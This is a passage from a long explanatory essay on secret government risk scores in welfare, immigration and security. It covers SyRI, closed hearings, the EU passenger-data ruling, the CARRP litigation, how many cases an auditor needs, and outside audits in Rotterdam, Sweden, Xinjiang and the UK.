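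An auditor could also have supplied much of what the court lacked by confirming that the model was a simple decision tree, repeating the inspectorate's validation, and comparing the rates at which SyRI flagged migrants and other residents. Auditors with access to a model can find errors that an agency has missed. An official study found errors in an algorithm that the Dutch probation service uses in some 44,000 cases a year to help judge whether someone will reoffend. The service's director called the findings "very confrontational" and said that much had to be done to ensure its algorithms were used correctly (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

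There are also strong reasons to doubt that an audit would have satisfied the court. The analysts saw the model and the data and checked for mistakes, but the court gave their work little weight because nobody outside could see how they did it. An outside auditor would have been more independent, but an audit with a secret method would have met the same objection. An audit of the model also does not help a person contest a particular report. If the records wrongly showed that a woman owned five cars, the auditor could approve the indicator and she would still be under suspicion.

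In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021), Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken argue that the court lent the secrecy some legitimacy by treating it as a defect that safeguards could repair. They think courts need at least some insight into the indicators and the model to supervise the government. They also regard transparency as only a precondition for asking whether the state should be placing people under suspicion in this way at all. An audit that finds a model accurate and unbiased does not answer that question.

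Their point about courts is persuasive if the judge receives only the auditor's conclusion. It is weaker if the auditor publishes the tests and the results by group, because a judge can then question the auditor's work without reading the indicators. Judges often rely on experts whose analysis they could not repeat.

An audit would have had the best chance of satisfying the court if the legislation had required it before each project, assigned it to a body with no stake in catching fraud, and extended it to both the choice of data and the analysts' selection. The State would probably also have had to tell people about their risk reports and let them correct the facts. Even then the outcome would have been uncertain, because the court weighed the shortcomings together and did not say which would have been enough on its own.

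### How far the judgment reaches

A court of first instance issued the ruling, which formally applies only to the winning organisations and the people whose interests they represent, though one of these organisations, Privacy First, represents all Dutch citizens in matters of privacy. The court reviewed legislation, not the performance of a particular score. It found that SyRI might discriminate, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated or that its flags were inaccurate. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment has few formal consequences for other systems.

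The judgment is a particularly weak precedent for national security. In paragraph 6.67 the court said that European case law on intercepting communications in criminal and security matters did not apply directly to SyRI. A government defending a counter-terrorism score could likewise argue that the SyRI judgment does not apply directly to security matters. The court also used principles from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to interpret Article 8. Appelman and colleagues consider this step poorly justified because the Convention and EU law are separate legal systems. Police investigations fall outside the GDPR, so the reasoning would be harder to apply to the German police's RADAR-iTE ratings.

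Administrative migration scores are closer to SyRI. Like SyRI, the marriage tool draws on ordinary records, and its flags lead to investigations. Britain is also a party to the Convention, but a British judge does not have to follow a Dutch district court.

### No appeal, but more data sharing

The State did not appeal. In an April 2020 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), the responsible state secretary at the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment wrote that one reason for accepting the judgment was that SyRI had not proved efficient and effective. No projects were running and no new requests had come in for some time. Appelman and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper report that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The court had not required the State to prove that the system worked.

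The state secretary wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards, and said that the interagency fraud teams would continue. The court had struck down only the provisions on SyRI, leaving in place the section that lets the same bodies exchange data to combat fraud. Journalists later found that the teams were still profiling residents in dozens of poor neighbourhoods, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. The indicators included having a baby as a single mother on welfare and having a partner abroad. Having a partner abroad is uncommon overall but much more common among migrants.

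Members of the coalition that had sued over SyRI said that the practices had continued. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* recounts that the minister ordered an outside review and that the government later announced it would stop all neighbourhood-based projects against benefit fraud. This happened only after journalists obtained the project documents, so the judgment alone had not brought such profiling under control.

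Parliament meanwhile considered a broader law on data-sharing partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), which critics called "Super SyRI". It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex care and safety cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The law does not directly replace SyRI, which dealt with welfare fraud. Appelman and colleagues noted that the 2021 version of the bill allowed the government to add partnerships by decree, including in social welfare. In June 2024, Parliament passed a separate act to secure its involvement in such additions.

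The WGS answers some of the court's objections. The trade publication Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data. SyRI's legislation contained no such duty. A committee also advises on whether the data processing is lawful. But in its opinion on the implementing decree, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, suggested changing the committee's membership to strengthen its independence and authority (Raad van State, 2024). The court had criticised SyRI's steering group for similar weaknesses.

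Members of parliament also tried to limit secrecy in the bill. Van Nispen and Buitenweg (2020), in *Amendement van de leden Van Nispen en Buitenweg*, proposed deleting an exception that let a participating body set aside a duty if it saw weighty reasons. They pointed out that people often do not know automated processing affects them. Buitenweg (2020), in *Amendement van het lid Buitenweg*, cited SyRI in proposing a ban on algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check. The proposed wording did not specify who must be able to check them, so it could have allowed an inspector to do so in private.

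In an earlier opinion, the Raad van State had found that the amended bill largely met the requirements for a law that restricts fundamental rights. It accepted that legislation could not exclude every risk, and thought that the professional and legal expertise of the staff who would handle the data mattered more than further rules. The Hague court had been stricter about SyRI and did not accept the work of trained analysts as a substitute for safeguards in the law.

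## What the affected person and the judge are allowed to see

The Hague court ruled on SyRI without seeing the risk model, and the British judges who read the secret marriage indicators did so in a session that the charity could not attend. In both cases, nobody with an interest in challenging the criteria could comment on them. Courts that hear national security cases have long had the same difficulty, and some rely on closed evidence, which the judge sees and the affected person does not. To make up for this, a security-cleared lawyer may read the material on the person's behalf, and the person may receive a gist, a summary that should include the essence of the case.

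### How a closed hearing works

In British civil cases, the procedure comes from the Justice and Security Act 2013. It has six main steps:

1. The government asks the court for permission to rely on closed evidence because disclosure would damage national security.
2. A government law officer appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who represents the excluded person's interests. At this stage the advocate can still talk freely with the person and their ordinary lawyers.
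3. The government gives the closed evidence to the judge and the special advocate. From then on, the advocate may not take instructions from the person or discuss the case with them unless the court allows it.
4. In a private hearing, the advocate argues that the person could safely see more. The judge can tell the government to release a document or write a gist.
5. At the trial, the person and their lawyers attend the open part and then leave. The advocate stays to question the government's witnesses about the closed evidence.
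6. The judge gives reasons in an open judgment and puts anything too sensitive for it in a closed one.

The ban on taking instructions is the main handicap, because special advocates learn what to ask from the secret file, and once they have seen it they can no longer ask the affected person. In the invented example, the special advocate can see that the woman's file shows indicator C, but only the woman knows that this is wrong. If the gist mentions C, she can send the advocate a document that disproves it, but if it reveals only that she scored above the cut-off, she won't know what to send.

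Special advocates can win cases, even for people who do not know what the case is about. In 2022 a data breach exposed the details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and from September 2023 a court order kept both the breach and the order secret. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Divisional Court publishes closed judgment in successful challenge* (2025), special advocates won a claim for a judge and a journalist whom the government had excluded from a relocation scheme. Neither claimant knew at the time about the decisions the advocates were challenging.

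The same litigation shows how much everyone in a closed hearing depends on the government's honesty. The Court of Appeal's *RA & AA v SSFCDA* (2026) recounts that in December 2023 the Ministry of Defence asked for more time to produce closed evidence. The person's ordinary lawyers did not know about the request. The special advocates agreed to it because they were given a misleading explanation, and the judge, Mr Justice Swift, relied on their agreement. He later found that officials who knew the truth had repeatedly failed to tell the government's lawyers, and he called their conduct "entirely reckless".

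Swift ordered the ministry to support future requests of this kind with a civil servant's statement in all the related closed cases. In a separate matter he dictated a sentence for a secret government policy. Ministers appealed against both orders. The Court of Appeal found no established procedure for a judge in one case to make an order that takes direct effect in another, although it thought Swift had other powers that might have achieved much the same. It also considered that ordering ministers to adopt a particular policy almost certainly goes beyond a judge's role.

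The ruling matters for risk scores, which may affect thousands of people in the same way, though it does not change what a person must be told about closed evidence. A judge who discovers in private that an indicator is faulty can find the whole practice unlawful if the case challenges that practice. If the case concerns only one person's flag, the judge cannot simply order the agency to correct other people's flags.

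### How much the state must tell the person

The European Court of Human Rights set the basic rule in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. A special advocate can make up for some secrecy, but only if the person knows enough to give the advocate useful instructions. The government had told some detainees about specific meetings, documents and purchases, which the court thought was enough. It had accused others of raising money for terrorists but withheld the evidence linking the money to terrorism, and the court found that these detainees had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

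Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. It held that the suspect must be told enough about the allegations to answer them, however strong the secret evidence seems. The government can still withhold its sources and much of the detail.

The minimum disclosure is lower when the person has less to lose. In *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), a defence ministry official had lost his security clearance without learning why, and he had no special advocate. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, mainly because independent Czech judges had seen the whole file. In *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020), the state had expelled two Pakistani students without telling them what they had supposedly done. The court ruled against Romania, even though Romanian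 judges had seen the classified documents. It set no fixed minimum for expulsions, but the less the state tells the person, the stronger the other safeguards have to be.

EU law is stricter where it applies. In *ZZ* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state barring an EU citizen from entering must tell them the essence of the grounds, even if it withholds the evidence. In *GM* (2022), a case about a man who had lost his refugee status in Hungary, the Court added that a judge's access to the file does not replace the person's own access.

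Most people flagged by a score face a search or a delay rather than detention, so they may be entitled to see very little under the human rights convention. These rules also help only people who know about a decision and can challenge it in court.

Even when a person has a right to a gist, a risk score raises a problem that the judges in these cases did not have to solve. An allegation such as "you met this man in May" concerns one person. The gist of a score would list the indicators that the agency believes apply to the person, and the agency uses the same indicators for everyone. In the invented score, one person could reach 50 points with A and C, and another with B, D and E. If they compared their gists, they would have the whole list. Agencies will therefore resist giving a specific gist, although a vague one would not let the person correct a mistake.

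### The EU ruling on passenger data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) applied some of these principles to automated screening in case C-817/19. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law implementing an EU directive. Under the directive, a unit in each member state compares airline booking data with police databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

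The judges were cautious partly because, in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks turned out to be false positives when officials reviewed the matches. They required staff to review every match individually, using objective criteria, and to pass on only people they had grounds to suspect. The criteria must cover both incriminating facts and facts in a passenger's favour. The unit must also keep records of its processing and revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

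The judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. They added that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would undermine both the staff review and the passenger's right to go to court.

*The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) describes the result as a de facto ban on machine learning. The ban's wording is narrower and covers models that change their own weights. A model that an agency trains once and then leaves unchanged, as the Home Office may have done with its marriage tool, does not do this. But the reasoning about opacity would also count against such a model if staff could not explain its flags. The directive does not cover marriages, so the Home Office tool is only a comparison.

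The ruling gives different people different access:

| Who | What they must be able to see or understand |
|---|---|
| The passenger, before going to court | How the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to sue, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| The passenger, in court | All the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them, except where state security is at risk |
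| The judge | The same material, with no exception for state security |
| The data protection officer | All the data the unit processes, including the criteria and databases |
| The national supervisory authority | The criteria and databases, when it investigates or audits |

This is much more than the Hague court had in the SyRI case. But the exception for state security could cover many terrorism cases, and fighting terrorism is a main purpose of the directive. The judges cited *ZZ* when stating this exception, so a passenger in such a case should still learn the essence of the grounds.

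The duty to help the passenger decide whether to sue is harder to apply. An agency could explain that the invented score adds points for five facts about a journey and that an official checks everyone who reaches 50. A passenger would then understand how the program works but could not tell whether it discriminates. The judges expressly wanted passengers to be able to challenge discrimination, and the share of each group that is flagged would be more useful for that than a description of the arithmetic.

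The unit may not use criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion or certain other characteristics, and the ban also covers indirect discrimination. Nationality is not on the directive's list, but a criterion that disadvantages one nationality will often disadvantage an ethnic group as well.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. The company did not have to hand over a complex formula, and telling her how different data about her would have changed the score might be enough. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's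 right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Under this approach, the body that wants secrecy no longer decides alone what to withhold. The approach is less useful against the police, whose investigations fall outside the GDPR, and the GDPR also lets legislators restrict the rights it grants for reasons such as public security. An explanation of what would have changed the result is also what someone trying to evade a migration score would want, so a court would have to decide whether people can easily change the facts in question.

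### What the lawyers saw in the CARRP case

American courts first ask whether the government has taken away a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. If it has not, the person has no constitutional right to a hearing or an explanation. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the terrorism watchlist, which contained more than a million people in 2017, because the evidence did not show that all the plaintiffs routinely suffered unusual delays at airports. People on the much smaller No Fly List, who cannot board flights at all, had more success. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a judge in Oregon found the complaints procedure available to them inadequate. The government then began to tell Americans whether they were on the list and, where it considered this safe, to summarise the reasons.

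*Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes CARRP, a secret vetting programme that the US immigration agency USCIS introduced in 2008. Officers looked for indicators of a national security concern in an applicant's work, education, travel, associations and other activities. They did not assign points, and a single indicator could be enough to put a person in the programme. USCIS did not tell applicants that they were in CARRP. Between 2013 and 2019, about 82 percent of the people in CARRP who had applied for citizenship were approved, but they waited much longer than other applicants. One of them, Noah Abraham, was an Iraqi refugee with leukaemia who applied in 2013 and lost his social security benefits in 2015 because he was not yet a citizen. USCIS interviewed and approved him shortly after he joined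 *Wagafe*, the lawsuit over CARRP that began in 2017.

In a discovery order, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2019) required USCIS to show the named plaintiffs' lawyers why it had put their clients in CARRP. Only the lawyers, the experts they hired and the court could see this material. Unlike British special advocates, the lawyers could keep talking to their clients after seeing it, as long as they didn't reveal what the files contained. But USCIS could black out any reason that came from the FBI or another law enforcement agency. Agencies other than USCIS were the first or only source of information for more than 90 percent of CARRP referrals, so this exception probably covered much of what the lawyers wanted. The judge also refused their request for a random sample of 100 files and suggested between one and five, too few to measure how often USCIS made mistakes.

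The lawyers also received a list of the people covered by the lawsuit but could not tell the people on it that they were listed. When people who suspected they were in CARRP contacted the lawyers, the lawyers asked the court for permission to interview a limited number of them, using a fixed set of questions (*Motion to Interview Limited Number of Persons*, 2020).

The government also wanted to keep much of the evidence from the public. *Order Regarding Material to Be Sealed and Designated as HSD* (2023), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, records a dispute over 143 documents. USCIS argued that releasing training slides would help dangerous people pass its vetting and that releasing figures by country could damage foreign relations. The court eventually unsealed some of the material, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, used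 it in a public briefing paper (ACLU, 2024).

The plaintiffs lost their claim that USCIS should have told them about CARRP and let them respond. The judge, Lauren King, held that they had a protected interest in a lawful decision on their applications but not in a prompt one. She also found no proof that officials had based refusals on anything outside the record that applicants can see. Such proof would be hard to get because, by her own account, officers used "lead vetting" to build a separate case for refusal from other evidence when the security information was classified or restricted. An applicant would see the reasons drawn from that evidence and might never learn what had prompted the search for it.

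King ruled for the plaintiffs on a narrower ground. USCIS had not explained why it adopted CARRP or what evidence it had considered, and it had ignored its duty to decide applications within a reasonable time. She could reach this conclusion from the agency's own policy papers, without deciding whether any indicator was good. If an agency has not kept a proper justification for a score, a court may be able to rule against it without resolving the dispute over secret criteria.

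The case ended in a settlement. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval* (2026), dated 2 July, gives USCIS until early February 2027 to rescind CARRP. USCIS may adopt a new security vetting policy, which applicants may challenge in a new lawsuit. The public notice warned people that the lawyers could not tell them whether the settlement covered them. Five people wrote in, all asking about their own applications.

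### Testing a statistical claim in private

A judge can usually assess for themselves whether a witness is believable or a document supports an allegation. A claim that a score is accurate or treats groups equally is harder to assess, because a true figure can support a wrong conclusion and the judge may not know which other figures to ask for. A special advocate may not know either, because they are a lawyer.

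USCIS referred 1.46 percent of citizenship applicants from majority-Muslim countries to the CARRP programme, compared with 0.12 percent of applicants from other countries. The government answered that, once in CARRP, the two groups had similar approval rates. But if 100,000 people from each group applied and 82 percent of those referred succeeded, CARRP would have delayed about 1,200 successful applicants from majority-Muslim countries and about 100 from the others. Similar approval rates are therefore compatible with a far heavier burden on one group. They are also weak evidence that the referrals were justified, because the agency that made the approval decisions also ran the programme.

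King knew about the gap in referrals because the plaintiffs had lawyers and an expert to present it. She still rejected the discrimination claim because American constitutional law required proof that USCIS had intended to discriminate. The expert reports did not include referral rates for individual countries, so she could not check the government's explanation that the gap reflected levels of terrorism. In a closed hearing without an opposing expert, a judge might hear only about the approval rates.

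One solution is to give the judge a technical adviser. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret, can appoint outside technical experts under a 2015 law. An adviser could tell the judge that the approval rates are not enough to decide the case and suggest what to request from the agency. But an adviser has no duty to argue for the affected person, and if the advice is secret, that person cannot point out mistakes in it.

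Giving the special advocate an expert would be better. British court rules already allow special advocates to call evidence in closed hearings. A cleared statistician could ask the agency to rerun the score without a particular indicator, or to list the flags and confirmed cases for each nationality. The statistician could also question the agency's analyst through the advocate, so the judge would hear two interpretations of the same figures. The expert would need the case data as well as the criteria, because the criteria alone do not show how many people the agency flags wrongly.

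The government would control the experts' security clearances and could end up choosing them from a small group of former officials. Experts would also find it hard to build on earlier work. In January 2026, government legal staff took closed documents from a special advocate's safe after she had used them successfully in a second case, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from Special Advocate* (2026). Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled in June that, except in exceptional circumstances, special advocates may use such documents only in the case for which they received them. An expert who found a flaw in a score could therefore be unable to rely on the earlier documents when the same score came up in another case. Paying for a new analysis each time would make little sense for a delayed wedding or a single airport search, so experts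 would be best used in a test case against the score as a whole.

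## What each audit finding requires, and what outsiders can learn

A statistician with security clearance, a judge's adviser or a journalist will meet less resistance if they ask for a few figures rather than the whole file. What they need depends first on whether they want to explain, audit or verify a score.

Explaining a score means giving one person the reasons for their result. Auditing it means examining many cases to judge whether the score meets a standard, such as equal treatment. Verifying it means confirming a specific claim, such as that the computer ran the rules the agency had approved. In the invented score, a clerk wrongly ticked C for a woman whose only true indicator was A. An explanation would let her correct her file. An audit of several hundred files might reveal how often clerks make this mistake, but might not include her file. Someone who only recomputed her total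 would get 50 and correctly report that the agency had applied its rule to the data it held.

### The least access for each finding

| Finding | What it means | Least access that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural regularity | The agency applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone | Code, weights and cut-off, with the date of each version and a sample of cases to recompute |
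| No forbidden indicator | The score does not use a characteristic that the law rules out | The complete list of indicators |
| No unjustified disparity | No group fares worse without a good reason | Flag rates by group to find a gap; the list of indicators and later outcomes by group to judge the reason for it |
| Predictive validity | The score separates people who later do the predicted thing from those who do not | Scores and later outcomes, including outcomes for some people with low scores |
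| Necessity | The agency could not reach its aim by less intrusive means | Later outcomes, results from alternatives such as random checks, and the supporting intelligence if the case for the score depends on it |

Only a finding on procedural regularity requires the code and weights. An auditor could test predictive validity without knowing any of the indicators. Necessity can be the hardest finding to establish from outside, because the agency's reasons may rest on secret evidence. For example, an agency may say that it screens a certain air route because of an informant's report, and nobody can assess that reason without reading the report.

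The two rows on discrimination follow the evidence that Reuben Binns, the Oxford computer scientist, gave the First-tier Tribunal in the marriage triage case. He wrote that an auditor can find direct discrimination by checking the indicators for a protected characteristic or something inseparable from one, such as having attended a single-sex school. The auditor needs only the list of indicators for this, assuming that each indicator has at least some effect on the result.

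Binns described two preliminary tests for indirect discrimination. An auditor can run the tool on representative samples of people and compare the results by group, or combine the list of indicators with outside statistics. For example, if occupation is an indicator and men and women tend to do different jobs, the auditor has reason to suspect an unequal effect by gender. If either test suggests an unequal effect, the agency has to justify it, and the auditor needs the list again to ask whether a different indicator would have worked as well. None of this requires knowing the exact weights, the type of model or its internal logic.

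Binns was right that weights are often unnecessary, but his method relies on the agency to supply a complete list that matches the tool in use. He also pointed out that a large age gap might suggest a sham marriage in most of the population but a genuine one in a minority where such gaps are normal. A model trained mostly on the majority would then make more mistakes about the minority. An auditor could not detect this from the list or the flag rates, and would need outcomes by group. Building nationality into the model, which the Home Office says it does not do, could make it more accurate for the minority. However, an auditor looking for direct discrimination would object to that kind of indicator.

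### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose that an agency really flags 20 percent of one nationality and 10 percent of another, and that an auditor can see a random sample of each. The auditor wants to run only a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference if the true rates are equal, and to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference that exists. Statisticians call these the significance level and the power of the test. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

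*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196,

or about 200. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance within each group, and the divisor is the square of the gap.

Small gaps between groups' flag rates take large samples to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Telling a rate of 20 percent from 15 percent takes about 900 people per group. Rare flags also require large samples, and telling 1 percent from half a percent takes about 4,700 people per group. The Home Office's graph of marriage triage results covered more than 1,250 couples for several nationalities, which is plenty to detect gaps of ten percentage points.

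Comparing how often flags are right in different groups takes more data, because only flagged people with a known outcome count. An auditor needs about 385 flagged people from each group to detect that flags are correct about 60 percent of the time in one and about 50 percent in the other. If the agency flags one person in ten, it must have scored about 3,850 people in each group.

### A police app in Xinjiang

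Outsiders have sometimes obtained this kind of material even when the agency did not intend to be audited. In early 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch got hold of a phone app used by police in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in huge numbers. Officers use the app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central system that collects data on residents and flags people for investigation.

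Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* describes how Cure53, a security company in Berlin, took the app apart, rebuilt some of its screens and read its source code. The investigators had no password, so they never logged in or connected to the police servers. A person who knew the app recognised it from the screenshots they showed him.

The code contained much of the list of indicators. Officers had to record whether a person belonged to one of 36 "person types" and whether they used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and Viber. The system sent officers to question people who used more electricity than normal or drove a car registered to someone else. Much of the system seemed to consist of simple "if this, then investigate" rules, and the investigators thought it might be less sophisticated than officials had claimed. They also thought that many of the indicators,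 perhaps most, had no clear connection with terrorism.

Some indicators concerned religion directly, such as donating to a mosque. Most did not mention religion or ethnicity, so the investigators could not establish from the list how much more often the police flagged Uyghurs than Han Chinese. They would have needed flag rates, which were stored on the servers. They could not see most of the central system or tell whether it also ranked people statistically, but they could still infer some things about it from small details. For example, the app let an officer record that a missing person had left Xinjiang. This suggested that the platform had no link to similar systems elsewhere in China, since a linked system would presumably have had that information.

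### Rotterdam's welfare score

The city of Rotterdam let journalists see far more. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and each year it investigated about a thousand of those with the highest scores. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for everything, Rotterdam released the source code and the list of 315 indicators and later, after contentious negotiations, the model file. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each indicator instead. The journalists found the data, without names or postcodes, in the code behind the charts, and the city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

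Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over so much. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes what usually happens in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, obtained government contracts that required validation tests of a benefit-fraud score called Fraudcaster. When it asked for the results, agencies resisted and called them proprietary or confidential.

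The journalists could run two kinds of test on the Rotterdam model. In the first, they scored the real people in the training data and compared how many in each group were in the riskiest tenth. In the second, they made two copies of the data, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference in the results came from the gender indicator.

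In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. When the journalists changed everyone's Dutch to poor in one copy of the data and good in the other, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

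The two tests can give different results. In the real data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men on a 0-to-1 scale, but the difference was almost 0.02 when only gender changed, because other features associated with being a woman partly offset the penalty. The journalists also ran the tests on artificial data that resembled the real data. There, men were slightly more likely to be flagged in the first test, although being a woman still raised a person's score. An auditor with only those flag rates would have concluded that the model was slightly harder on men. The list of indicators would have been enough to show that the model used gender, as Binns argued, but auditors needed the model itself to find the direction and size of the effect.

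The second test changes one feature at a time, which can create profiles that few real people have, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The model's output for these profiles may mean little. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, and age was the model's most important indicator.

The journalists did not get the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not tell whether the women the model flagged had broken the rules as often as the men it flagged. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings and said its own tests had found similar bias. Its code included a script for comparing flag rates by gender, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

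### Sweden's parental benefit score

Until 2025, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to score people who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It refused to give Lighthouse Reports the code, the indicators or even the number of people it had flagged. When the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it called those confidential too. But a separate supervisory body, the ISF, had examined the score in 2018, and it released its data under the same freedom-of-information law.

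Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes data on 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data included whether the investigator found a mistake in each person's claim. The journalists could therefore use the random cases to estimate how often each group actually made mistakes, and compare this with the model's selections.

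The model flagged women more than 1.5 times as often as men, although the random sample did not show that women made more mistakes. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women more than 1.7 times as often. Its flags were also slightly less likely to be right for women. The finding about women is the strongest in the study because every measure pointed the same way.

The results for people with a foreign background are harder to interpret. The model picked them about 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish background, and wrongly flagged those who had made no mistake 2.4 times as often, yet its flags on them were 1.2 times as likely to be right. Suppose, for example, that the agency scores 10,000 people from each group and flags 100 with a foreign background and 40 with a Swedish one. If 30 percent of the first flags and 25 percent of the second are right, the agency has wrongly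 flagged 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second. Its flags are more reliable for people with a foreign background, even though it wrongly flags more than twice as many of them. Whether the disparity is justified is a legal question that these figures can't settle, because it depends on how much an investigation burdens people and what else the agency could have done.

The choice of measure also determines whether a score passes an agency's own checks. After the ISF's criticism, the Swedish agency designed an equal-treatment test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people the model picks is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up about 44 percent of the random sample, so the model could have picked 78 women for every 22 men and passed. When the journalists applied the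 test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, because the model picked too few of them, but they passed the second. The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision.

### Visa streaming and IPIC

For British visa applications, the evidence came from an official inspector and a lawsuit. *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), describes a "Streaming Tool" that the Home Office had used since 2015. This Access database gave points for an applicant's nationality, for immigration offences linked to similar applicants, and for factors such as occupation, age and travel history. The total determined a red, amber or green rating. For African visitor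 visas, officials granted 99.5 percent of green applications and 55 percent of red ones.

The Home Office said the rating was only indicative. The inspector watched an official grant two red applications and accepted that red did not mean automatic refusal. But officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one with nothing against it, so following the rating was easier than departing from it. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* reports that the inspector was less sure that officials judged every green application on its merits, given their daily targets.

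The lawsuit, brought by the charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants with help from the legal group Foxglove, revealed the role of nationality. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office admitted in a letter that nationality was one of the factors and that applicants from certain "suspect" countries automatically got a red rating. Computer Weekly reported that neither the weights nor the names of the countries became public. Direct use of nationality did not by itself make the tool unlawful, because British law allows ministers to authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities.

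The claimants' better argument was that the ratings could reinforce themselves. A country could get on the list because its nationals had many "adverse events", and a refused visa counted as one. At the inspector's rates, 1,000 green applications would lead to 5 refusals and 1,000 red ones to 450. Once a country was rated red, the extra refusals could keep it there. Red applications may well have been weaker on average, so the rating may not have caused the whole difference, but the published grant rates could not separate the two effects. An experiment that hid the rating from officials for a random set of red applications could have done so. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated and stopped using it in August 2020, before a court could rule.

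The documents that Privacy International obtained on IPIC, the Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases, show that staff can filter cases by nationality, but not whether they do. To find that out, an auditor would need the log of filters that staff applied and the share of each nationality's cases that IPIC put forward. The rate at which caseworkers reject its recommendations would also indicate how effective human review is.

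### Where outside audits fall short

Outsiders often can't calculate a group's flag rate because they don't know how many of its members the agency screened. If a lawyer finds that 60 of 100 flagged people come from one country, she still needs to know how many people from that country were screened. In Sweden, the journalists had to estimate the size of each group from a random sample of 1,047 people. With a sample that size, the estimated share of women could be wrong by about three percentage points in either direction. That error alone means the model could have flagged women anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as men. Women were flagged more often across that whole range, but the same uncertainty could make a result for a small minority inconclusive.

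Agencies usually know outcomes only for the people they chose to investigate. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent of the welfare recipients the city investigated at random. An auditor who treated the training data as representative of all recipients would estimate more than twice the actual rate of rule-breaking and learn nothing about the people the model missed.

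The outcome may also be a poor stand-in for what the agency is looking for. The Swedish agency's fraud estimates count any claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, though nobody has looked into the parent's intentions. Nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes count as deliberate under that definition, but raising the threshold to four days lowers the share to just over 6 percent.

The score has often changed by the time outsiders finish auditing it. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70 percent of the indicators were the same in 2020–21 as in 2017–18. The Home Office replaced its Streaming Tool with a system called the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* examined afresh.

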